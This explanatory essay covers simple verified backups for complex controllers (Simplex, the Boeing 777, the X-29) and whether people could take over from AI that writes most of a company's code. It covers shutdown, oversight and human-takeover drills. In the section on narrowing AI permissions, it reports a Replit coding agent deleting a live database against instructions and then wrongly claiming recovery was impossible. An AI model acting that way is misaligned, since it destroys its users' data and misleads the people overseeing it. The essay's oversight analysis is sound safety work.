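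The fast sorter works on the list first. A small, proven program lets it move items but not add, delete or change any. Without this restriction, a faulty sorter could return a list of zeros, which would count as sorted. The small program then goes through the result once to check the order. If the order is wrong, or the fast sorter exceeds its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

For a million items, bubble sort needs up to about 500 billion comparisons, a fast sorter about 20 million, and the check about one million. At 100 million comparisons per second, bubble sort takes up to about 83 minutes, the fast sorter a fifth of a second, and the check a hundredth of a second. The user gets a correct list even if the fast sorter fails, but then has to wait for it.

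The guarantee holds no matter what does the fast sorting, and Sha notes that this includes a person. A simple machine can therefore guard against the people in a system. Sha's other example is a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery, which must stay safe however often they press the button.

### Why the backup should be simple

Lecture slides based on Sha's, the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, argue that a simple backup is a better use of money than several complex programs that check one another. They assume that the probability of a program working throughout a period *t* is

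*R* = e^(−*kCt*/*E*),

where *C* is the program's complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant.

Suppose spending the whole budget on one complex program gives it a 90% chance of working throughout a mission. If three teams each write a version with a third of the budget, each version has only a 73% chance. Even if the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two work is 82%, so following the majority is less reliable than using the single program. But if half the budget goes to a backup with a tenth of the complexity, the backup has a 98% chance of working.

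The formula is a rough assumption, and the main program is less reliable when it gets only half the budget. That matters less when its failure only slows the service. The backup must also differ from the main program, since identical systems can fail together, as those at NATS did.

### The region a backup can recover from

A flight controller that has pitched an aircraft too steeply can't undo it, whereas a computer that has sorted a list badly can discard the result and start again from the original. There may also be no way to tell whether a particular command was right, just as people often can't tell whether a chess engine's quiet move is sound.

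Sha's solution is a switch that checks where each command from the complex controller would take the machine. If the command might take it beyond what the backup can stabilise, the switch rejects it. Otherwise, the command goes through. Improving the complex controller doesn't make this check harder. A person who overrides a machine has to be right where the machine is wrong, but the switch only needs an accurate description of what the backup can handle.

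Engineers use the term "recoverable region" for the states that the backup can handle. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) defines it by two conditions. No state in the region breaks the safety rules, and if the backup takes over anywhere in the region, the machine never leaves it. The second condition is necessary because a machine can be unharmed when it is already too late for the backup to save it, like a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall.

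A made-up example shows how to find such a region. Let *x* be how far some quantity has strayed from its proper value, such as the angle of an aircraft's nose. Left alone, *x* drifts away at a rate of *a* times *x*, so it drifts faster the further it has gone. The backup can push back with a strength of at most *U*. At full strength,

rate of change of *x* = *ax* − *U*.

The push is stronger than the drift only if *x* is below *U*/*a*. Beyond that point, *x* keeps growing however well the backup is programmed. More generally, Stein (2003), a control engineer with long experience at Honeywell, urges all control engineers to remember that an unstable system under control is stable only locally, so a large enough disturbance can still drive it out of control.

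If the backup needs *t* seconds to start pushing, *x* meanwhile grows by a factor of e^(*at*). The backup can then recover only if *x* was below

(*U*/*a*) × e^(−*at*)

when the main controller failed. The table uses *a* = 2 per second and *U* = 1.

| Delay before the backup acts | Largest *x* it can recover from |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| 0.05 seconds | 0.45 |
| 0.25 seconds | 0.30 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.18 |
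| 1 second | 0.07 |

Suppose an automatic backup responds in 0.05 seconds, while a person needs a second to notice the failure and reach for the controls. The person's recoverable region is then 15% as wide as the automatic backup's.

Skill can't make up for a slow reaction. A crude automatic backup that never uses more than half of the available strength can still recover from an *x* of 0.23. That is more than three times the limit for a person who uses the full strength perfectly but starts one second after the failure. To match the backup, the person would have to start pushing within 0.4 seconds of the failure.

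With the same numbers, suppose the switch checks a command every 0.05 seconds, keeps *x* below 0.45, and guards against a main controller that can push as hard as the backup. At an *x* of 0.40, a command to do nothing would let *x* drift to 0.44, so the switch allows it. A command to push outwards at full strength would take *x* to 0.49, so the switch rejects it and the backup takes over. At an *x* of 0.20, the switch would allow the same outward push, even if it was a mistake, because the backup could still recover.

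### The Boeing 777's older control laws

Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its flight control system has three channels, each with processors of three different makes, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. This protects the aircraft against broken or badly designed processors, but not against a mistake in the control laws, the rules that turn pilot commands and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces.

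The 777 therefore has two sets of control laws. Boeing wrote the normal set specifically for this aircraft, and it is complex and gives optimised control in a wide range of conditions. The secondary set is based on laws for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. In Sha's account, the 777 should stay within what the older laws can stabilise even while the newer ones are in control.

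Sha counts the 747's control laws as simple because engineers understand them well, and confidence in them comes from decades of flying. An organisation that replaces an old controller with a better one may therefore already own a suitable backup. It still has to keep the new controller within the old one's limits, which is harder to justify once people have seen how much more the new one can do.

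### The X-29, which no pilot could fly unaided

The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was much more unstable than a passenger jet. NASA's *The X-29* (2003) reports that two X-29s made 436 flights between 1984 and 1992. The designers accepted the instability to reduce drag and relied on computers to adjust the control surfaces up to 40 times a second.

In the worst flight conditions, a deviation in the X-29A's pitch (the up-and-down angle of its nose) doubled in about 0.15 seconds (Bosworth and Cox, 1989, *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft*). At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in half a second and a hundredfold in a second.

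Stein compares such aircraft to a stick balanced upright on the hand. A short stick falls away faster than a long one, and balancing becomes much harder below about a foot and a half (46 centimetres). By Stein's formula, a stick of that length falls away about as fast as the X-29 did at its most unstable. A person can just about balance such a stick with full attention, but a pilot would have had to take over from a failed computer, with the deviation already growing, while also flying the aircraft. HistoryNet's *Can you identify this forward-swept-wing X-plane?* says that even a test pilot could not have compensated for the instability.

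Experiments in the 1960s support the view that response speed limits people here. In *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research* (Jex, McDonnell and Phatak, 1966), people had to stabilise a system that became more and more unstable until they lost control. How much instability they could handle depended mainly on their delay in responding.

The X-29's fallback was therefore a second set of computers. Each of its three digital computers had an analogue backup, which calculated with electronic circuits instead of software. If one digital computer failed, the other two carried on, and if a second failed, the aircraft switched to the analogue system. *Operational Viewpoint of the X-29A Digital Flight Control System* (Chacon and McBride, 1988) reports that this backup had its own sensors for rotation and air pressure, and could recover the aircraft from anywhere in its flight envelope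 (the range of speeds and altitudes it was meant to fly in).

The backup was much simpler than the main system. In ordinary flight, the digital computers stabilised the aircraft's pitch using three measurements: how fast the nose was turning, the aircraft's acceleration and the position of the canards (the small wings near the nose). The backup used only the first (Grauer, 2025, *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*).

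Grauer's figures imply that, at Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet, the simple backup could tolerate more delay than the digital control system, though it had less margin if the control surfaces lost some of their effect. About 0.06 seconds of extra delay would have made the aircraft unstable under the backup, compared with about 0.04 seconds under digital control. Both delays are far shorter than the time a person needs to notice a failure and respond.

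The pilot still flew the aircraft after a switch to the backup. The pilot used the stick to set how fast the nose should rise or fall, and the circuits made the rapid corrections needed to achieve that rate. The pilot still made the decisions that people have time for, such as where to go and when to land, but never had to stabilise the aircraft by hand.

Unlike a Simplex switch, which checks where each command would lead, the switch NASA describes responded to failed computers. The three digital computers compared their results every cycle. This comparison could reveal a computer that disagreed with the others, but not a mistake that all three made. The analogue circuits could have protected the aircraft from such a mistake only if something else had triggered the switch in time.

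### What staying recoverable costs

The X-29's engineers originally wanted the analogue backup to use the same fixed settings at every speed. Sefic and Maxwell (1986), in *X-29A Technology Demonstrator Flight Test Program Overview*, report that simulations showed this wouldn't work across the full flight envelope. To avoid delaying the first flights, the team limited the aircraft to a smaller envelope that the fixed settings could cover while engineers redesigned the system. The aircraft first flew in December 1984 and stayed within that smaller envelope until it received the full system in autumn 1985.

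The designers also gave up some agility. Turning the nose of a very unstable aircraft takes little force, and most of the control force goes into stopping it. Bosworth and Cox explain that the designers weren't sure how accurate their mathematical models were, so they limited how sharply the aircraft could pitch to make sure the controls could always stop the movement. Pilots found the aircraft sluggish. After test flights showed which parts of the models were right, engineers could adjust the controls for a quicker response.

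Part of the restriction therefore came from uncertainty, and it eased as engineers learned more about the aircraft. The rest is permanent, because the machine has to stay out of any conditions the backup really can't handle, even if the main controller handles them well.

Suppose the machine in the made-up example performs better the larger *x* is. With the automatic backup, it can work at an *x* of up to 0.45. With a person who needs one second to act, it has to stay below 0.07 and loses most of its performance. If its owners run it at 0.40 anyway and rely on the person as the backup, that person will fail every time, however carefully the owners chose and trained them.

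The chess agents that suited a weak partner also gave up performance, since they scored poorly on their own. In both cases, the owners have to decide before anything goes wrong how much performance to give up, even though they see the loss every day and don't see the benefit.

### Backups for controllers that learn

Controllers that learn from data are obvious candidates for this design, because engineers can rarely prove that a large neural network is safe. Maderbacher and colleagues treat the main controller as a black box, so their guarantee doesn't depend on how it works. They try to improve performance. Calculations of where a machine might end up tend to overestimate the range, so the region that engineers can prove recoverable is usually smaller than the real one, and the switch then activates the backup when there is no danger.

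The method enlarges the known region while the machine is running. When the main controller proposes a command that leads outside this region, a program tries to prove that the backup could cope from there. If the proof succeeds, the new states join the region and the command goes ahead. If it fails, the program searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that would bring the machine back into the known region. The backup takes over only if neither attempt succeeds.

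In the researchers' simplest example, a value must stay between −3 and 8, and the main controller tries to keep it as high as possible. At first, the proven region runs only from −1 to 2. A further proof raises the upper limit to 4, and two patches to the backup raise it to 6 and then 8. The main controller's initial loss of performance was mostly unnecessary, because the backup could handle more than the first proof showed and was easy to improve.

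The researchers also simulated a racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The backup steered the car to the middle of the track and stopped it. In one test of 15,000 steps, or seven and a half laps, the backup intervened 123 to 268 times (0.8% to 1.8% of steps), depending on how large an area the program tried to prove safe at once. Larger areas required fewer proofs, but more of them failed.

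Checking a command against the known region took about 10 milliseconds on a desktop computer, fast enough for 40 commands a second. A new proof took up to a second, and in that time a deviation like the X-29's could grow a hundredfold. A machine like that would have to run on its backup during the proof and use the result the next time. Finding patches was much slower, taking four hours for ten simulated laps at Spielberg and 18 hours for ten at Silverstone, so the researchers recommend doing this in a simulator before the machine goes into use.

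The guarantee would also cover a neural network, but the experiments don't show how well one would perform under it. The racing controllers followed waypoints along the track, and the controllers in a second case study, on water tanks, used constant or random settings. The simulated car could also change speed instantly. A real car needs distance to stop, so its recoverable region would be smaller, and its backup would have to step in earlier.

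In *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, Mehmood, Bak and colleagues allow even the backup to be a program that nobody has proved safe. At each step, the backup generates a sequence of commands that begins with the main controller's next command and ends in a state that is easy to keep safe. A checking program tests whether the sequence is safe. If it is, the machine stores the sequence and carries out the main controller's command. If not, the machine follows the safe sequence it stored at the previous step.

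In simulations, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach targets on the far side without colliding, and 15 F-16 aircraft flew through the centre of a circle while keeping 1,500 feet apart. The aircraft's backup was a collision-avoidance system that itself used neural networks. This design is safe only if the checking program has an accurate model of the machine and finishes before the next command is due.

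### When there is no simple backup

In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a thesis that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) notes that engineers had found Simplex hard to use because it wasn't clear what kinds of problem it solves. Simplex suits tasks with a minimum that the system must deliver and some desirable extras. For example, a list must be sorted correctly and preferably quickly, and a car must avoid collisions and preferably arrive on time.

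Even when it is clear what a backup must achieve at minimum, there may be no simple way to achieve it. A chess player might settle for not losing, but nobody has a simple program that provably avoids defeat from ordinary middlegame positions. According to the Purdue slides, Sha found a systematic method for building backups for machines whose behaviour engineers can approximate with a set of linear equations, each valid in part of the machine's range. For other machines, building a proven backup can be as hard as the original problem.

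Stopping is often the easiest backup to prove safe, as with the simulated racing car. But an aircraft in flight or a pacemaker can't just stop, and there may be no simple way to do the work that has to continue.

People may also not know exactly what a backup can handle. Engineers calculate the recoverable region from a model of the machine, and physical damage can make that model wrong. If an aircraft loses part of its tail, the region its engineers proved safe was calculated for the intact aircraft. A switch that still relies on that region may act too late or hand over to a backup that no longer works.

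The switch also needs accurate information about the machine's current state. Crenshaw worked with small test cars that sometimes collided because a camera system misjudged their positions. A new version located them correctly at least 99% of the time and also gave a confidence level for each estimate, so that the cars could stop when their positions were uncertain. Using the backup in response to uncertainty is sensible if stopping has little downside and the uncertainty is rare.

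The hardest cases are open-ended tasks with no list of unsafe states. An engineer can say which angles and speeds an aircraft must avoid, but it is much less clear what a program that gives business advice must avoid, since the harm may depend on what its users do with the advice months later. A simple rule can still cover part of the danger. For example, a small, proven program could enforce a spending limit on a purchasing program. The limit would keep the company solvent, but it would not prevent a long series of bad purchases that were each affordable.

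When a simple backup works, it can make a later human takeover possible. In the example, the recoverable region shrinks with delay only because *a* is positive, so deviations grow if nobody acts. If the backup can bring the machine to a state where deviations don't grow, a person can take a second or an hour to respond without shrinking the region. For a car, that may mean stopping at the side of the road. The X-29 reached such a state only on the ground, so the pilot and the analogue circuits first had to land it together.

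## What could people take over from AI that does most of the work?

The X-29's designers knew before its first flight that no pilot could do the computers' job, so they built a backup system to do it. Software companies have come to depend on AI more gradually. Their engineers wrote nearly all the code themselves until recently, so going back to that sounds like a realistic fallback.

Figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggest how hard taking over would be. In September 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures come from a securities filing summarised in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

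### A forty-fifth of the output

If Claude became unavailable and the engineers returned to their 2024 pace, they would write about 1/45 as much code as they do now. The code they now produce in a day would take them nine working weeks.

This exaggerates the loss, because lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the median estimate in a poll of 130 research staff was about four times as much output. If code volume still overstates output by a factor of two, writing by hand would deliver 4% to 5% of current output. That is still very little, and the staff were only guessing at their own productivity.

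In other ways, the 2024 pace may be an overestimate. Engineers then were working on code that people had mostly written, and they could already copy and paste code that AI suggested. Anyone who resumed the work now would inherit code that Claude had mostly written, and might not have programmed for a long time. The Next Web mentions an Anthropic engineer who hadn't written any code in five months.

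When Britain's flight plan program failed, new plans kept arriving, but a company can usually postpone a new feature because its finished software keeps running without it. Engineers who take over from an AI therefore only need to keep up with urgent repairs, such as closing a security hole or restoring a crashed service, and can add features more slowly than the AI did.

Even urgent repairs could be too much for engineers to take over. Suppose these repairs took 10% of engineers' time in 2024, and urgent faults have since increased in proportion to the amount of new code. The repairs would now take 4.5 times as many hours as the engineers have. They could keep up only if each line of new code caused less than about a fifth as many urgent faults as in 2024, and they could still fix each fault as quickly.

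### Code that few people have read

Fixing a fault quickly depends on understanding the code around it. Suppose an engineer added 100 lines a day in 2024 and adds 4,500 now. At five seconds a line, reading the new code would take over six hours a day. If nobody read it at the time, a successor would need more than nine months of full-time reading to get through a year of that engineer's code.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude also automatically reviews changes before they join the main code, and the company estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. But if Claude fails, Anthropic loses the code's author and one of its reviewers at the same time, much as Britain's air traffic service lost two computers that ran the same software.

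Anthropic writes that reviews and approvals in its security process "still have humans in the loop", though AI agents also drive them. The software developer Simon Willison reports that people review critical changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, while the team relies increasingly on automated review for the product's outer layers. This is a sensible use of limited attention because it keeps people familiar with the code whose failure would matter most. But a fault in an outer layer can still be urgent, and fewer people will know where to look for it.

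In an internal survey, Anthropic found that its engineers and researchers used Claude most often to fix errors and learn about the codebase. If they lost access to Claude, these are the first two things they would need to do themselves.

### What people still do better

So far, the main obstacles to taking over are the amount of work AI does and people's unfamiliarity with it. Unlike a chess player facing Stockfish, a good engineer can still do many programming tasks that AI can't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of the research tasks the company's agents received that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

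*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. If an agent gives up on such a task, a person who takes over may well do better. People who regularly take over from agents also stay in practice.

Longer tasks depend on people even more. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully needed human intervention. So when AI is said to have done the work, a person has often stepped in at some point, and these interventions are small-scale takeovers or overrides.

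None of these figures comes from a random sample of research work. Researchers choose what to give an agent, and they probably hold back the tasks they expect it to fail. The figures also go out of date quickly. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, concluded in November 2026 that models' abilities at AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

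Early signs suggest that people are losing the habits that would support a takeover. Kahn reports that OpenAI ended its internal help sessions because agents now do the troubleshooting. Such sessions also spread knowledge of the systems among staff. An agent that answers the same questions privately may solve the problems faster without passing on that knowledge.

### Ways to carry on with less

If a company can't replace its AI, it can do less in several ways, the simplest of which is to pause new work. A pause of a day or two does little harm because the existing software still runs. Over several months, competitors move ahead and security faults accumulate, and the people who could have used the pause to learn the code may be busy with emergencies. Companies have published little about what their engineers did during AI service outages in 2025 and 2026, and an outage of a few hours would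 mostly test whether they could wait for service to return.

**Narrowing what the AI may do** lets the company keep most of its output. The company might withdraw the AI's access to customers' data, or require a person to approve any change to a live system. Blocking access to a database prevents an agent from deleting it, even if the agent ignores its instructions. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* and call permissions and separate environments the first line of defence.

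Narrowing what the AI does is useless during an outage, since it assumes the AI is still working. It also has limits when the AI is available, because people must do the work they take away from the AI. If Anthropic's engineers took back 5% of the current volume of code, each would have to write more than twice as much as in 2024. They could take back about 2% at their 2024 pace, so they would have to choose which code to write carefully.

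**Returning to an older system** can mean using an earlier AI model or restoring an earlier version of the software. Using an earlier model preserves far more output than working by hand. If OpenAI went back to its March 2026 agents, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided would halve, assuming the improvement since then came entirely from the agents. But an older model from the same developer may share the newer one's flaws, and both become unavailable if the developer's service fails. A model from another developer avoids the second problem if someone has already set up access and tested it on the company's code.

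Restoring an earlier version of software works well if people notice a fault soon after a change. The longer they take to notice, the more later work they lose by going back. If code is being written at 45 times the 2024 rate, undoing one week of changes discards as much code as engineers wrote in 45 weeks at the 2024 rate, and any security fixes made that week are lost too. Database changes can be hard to undo even when the old program is easy to restore.

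**Working by hand at reduced volume** needs no AI, so it is the only one of these fallbacks that could keep producing new code through a complete loss of AI. But it relies on people who know the system, and none of the other three keeps them in practice. A company could find out how much its engineers can manage by asking one team to maintain its software without AI for an ordinary week.

### When should a supervisor take back control?

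Often the AI has made a few mistakes but has not failed completely, and a supervisor has to decide whether to step in. Yan and colleagues built a mathematical model of this decision.

In this model, a project is always in one of two regimes. In the autonomous regime, an AI with fixed behaviour chooses what to do, with only a small automatic safeguard. In the human-directed regime, a person chooses what to do and how much effort to spend checking the AI, which still makes suggestions. The second regime is more reliable but costs more.

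The reason to switch is that mistakes tend to come in clusters. One of the researchers' examples is a coding agent that tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing when the step was there. A false belief like that can lead to the next wrong action. In simplified form,

rate of new mistakes = baseline + (1 − *c*) × lingering effect of past mistakes,

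where *c* is the checking effort. With no checking, *c* is 0 and past mistakes have their full effect, which fades with time. If *c* were 1, past mistakes would cause no new ones, but the baseline would remain. For example, if the baseline is 0.2 mistakes an hour and recent ones add another 0.6, raising *c* from 0 to 0.5 cuts the rate from 0.8 to 0.5.

The supervisor also chooses a switching rate, which sets how urgently to change regimes. At a constant rate of *v* per hour, the average wait for a switch is 1/*v* hours, and the chance of switching within *h* hours is 1 − e^(−*vh*). A rate of 2 per hour gives an average wait of half an hour and a 39% chance of switching within 15 minutes. That delay may suit a manager moving staff between projects, but it would not have saved Replit's database. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model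 leaves out.

A learning program then searched for the policy with the highest overall score in a simulated project. The score goes up for good work and down for operating, checking, switching and unpredictable results. A score of −93 is therefore better than −98.

| Policy | Project starts under AI control | Project starts under human control |
|---|---|---|
| AI always in control | −98.1 | |
| Person always in control | | −96.0 |
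| Learned switching, without a record of when mistakes happened | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Learned switching, with that record | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Approximate best, with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

Switching between human and AI control beat staying with either one, as long as the policy could use the timing of past mistakes. It achieved 93% of the possible improvement over permanent AI control and 75% of the possible improvement over permanent human control. Without a record of that timing, a project that started under human control would have done better to stay there.

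The right amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. At the standard setting, projects that began under AI control spent 46% of their time under human control. This fell to 0.9% when past mistakes had half as much effect on new ones, and rose to 74% when they had one and a half times as much. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the person's share from 76% to 14%.

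The idea that mistakes cluster has some support outside the simulation. Knowing about earlier mistakes improved predictions of later ones in two sets of agent records. However, the coding set used for testing contained only 52 mistakes in 78 sessions, and the researchers call their labels provisional. The consequences of taking over come from the simulator's assumptions, such as that the supervisor sees each mistake as soon as it happens and that checking works.

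Those assumptions become less realistic as the skill gap widens. A supervisor can't respond to a cluster of mistakes they don't recognise, and their own choices may be worse than the AI's even when it is performing badly. The human-directed regime also keeps the AI as an assistant, so the model doesn't show how people would manage without the AI.

The model also assumes a fixed fee for each handoff, however long the AI has been in control. Bainbridge's operators became less able to take over the longer they only watched. If that happens here, the true fee rises the longer the AI stays in control. In the simulation, higher fees made projects stay longer in whichever regime they started in, so a company that starts with AI in control would take over less and less often. Even if leaving the AI in control were the right choice each time, the company could end up with nobody able to take over.

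### The authority to stop, without an alternative

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down, yet find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. If hospitals, banks or power companies rely on the system, stopping it can itself cause serious harm.

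Dependence on an AI system weakens people's power to stop it, because stopping becomes more expensive. Suppose a suspected fault would cause £20 million of damage if real, and stopping the system would prevent all of it. If stopping costs £1 million in lost service, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault exceeds 5%. If the organisation comes to depend on the system and stopping costs £10 million, the chance must exceed 50%. At £25 million, the organisation would lose less by keeping the system running, even if it were certain that the fault was real.

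The off switch works equally well in all three cases, but they differ in how strong the evidence must be before anyone should use it, and strong evidence usually arrives late. A fallback that preserved 80% of the service would reduce the cost of stopping from £25 million to £5 million, and stopping would again make sense at a 25% chance of a fault. The fallback is valuable even if nobody ever uses it, because it makes the threat to stop credible.

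Sienicki and Sienicki don't think this loss of control is inevitable. They recommend independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for the transition. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how dependent any organisation has become. It also applies more strongly to AI that runs a service than to AI that writes software. If Anthropic stopped Claude from writing code tomorrow, its existing programs would still run, but a hospital that lost the AI assigning its beds would need another way to assign them within hours.

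Critch and Krueger compare the problem to replacing an employee with essential duties who leaves without warning. Companies prepare by writing instructions that colleagues with less experience and context can follow. Whole industries often lack such plans, and when a company becomes "too big to fail", the government has no way to replace it if it malfunctions. Critch and Krueger suggest drills in which people practise taking over from AI, which might also slow the loss of human skill. Early tests could use another AI system in place of the person, which is cheaper, but the stand-in must be no more capable than the people it represents, or situations they can't handle will pass the test.

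### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act protects people's power to stop a system more than their ability to carry on without it. Article 14 requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override them, or halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure, but it doesn't require anyone to be able to do the system's task. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must also enable overseers to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that people tend to rely on machines too much.

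An overseer can therefore satisfy the article by rejecting a bad output without being able to produce a good one. Overseers must also be free not to use the system in a particular situation. That freedom depends on the organisation having something else to use, which the article doesn't require. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the competence it requires is in overseeing the system.

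The words "safe state" may require more. If halting a system would endanger people and there is no other way to halt it safely, the article could be read as requiring the provider to arrange a fallback, such as a simpler backup or a staffed degraded mode. It doesn't specify who or what provides the fallback, or how much of the service must continue. The next article, on accuracy and robustness, mentions backup plans, but only as one possible way to make a system robust.

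Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring that people be able to do a system's work themselves in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. But checking one match is much easier than searching the crowd without the system.

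These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure. Software development is not on the list. A power company's AI control system may have to meet Article 14, while the coding agent that wrote most of its software does not.

### How long will people stay useful?

Some people expect AI to need human partners for only a short time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that an AI able to design its own successor without human help "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (quoted in The Decoder). By November 2026, the company thought progress was about to accelerate drastically (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026). In medicine, Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI to be ready to work alone in parts of care by 2030.

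According to OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that its agents could not finish unaided fell from 77% in March to 54% in October. If it kept falling at that rate, about 30% every seven months, it would reach 10% in mid-2029. Two measurements are a very weak basis for a forecast, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest. As agents improve, researchers may also give them harder tasks, which would hide part of the improvement.

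Others expect people and AI to keep working together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a Salesforce conference that if Claude writes 90% of the code, a company usually needs just as many engineers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. The engineers move to review, supervision and complex problems, and the company produces more. That works as long as people are better than AI at the remaining 10% and there is demand for the extra output. OpenAI, too, said in November 2026 that "humans are still central to AI development", Udinmwen reports.

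Scientists who use AI also stay involved in the work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. This shows that they stay engaged where their knowledge is most relevant, though it doesn't show that their follow-ups improved the results. All three researchers are affiliated with OpenAI, and the scientists had chosen to join a ChatGPT plan.

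In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) thinks human scientists remain superior in physical grounding, flexibility, practical knowledge of experiments, and recognising which questions are important. But King also says that progress towards a goal of automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule. How long the partnership between scientists and AI lasts depends largely on whether AI acquires these human strengths too. Laboratory robots may erode people's advantage in practical experiments. People may keep deciding which questions matter for longer, partly because that depends on what people want as well as what is true.

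Even a lasting partnership wouldn't necessarily keep people able to take over. Most of the skills Nickel listed for centaur chess were of little use without an engine, and the same may be becoming true of programming skills. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the team now hires mostly generalists, because many traditional programming skills matter less when AI handles the details. Generalists may be the best people to work with Claude, but they would struggle to maintain the code it writes on their own. A company that also wants people who can maintain code without AI will have to pay for that skill separately, for example by having a few engineers maintain its most critical programs by hand.
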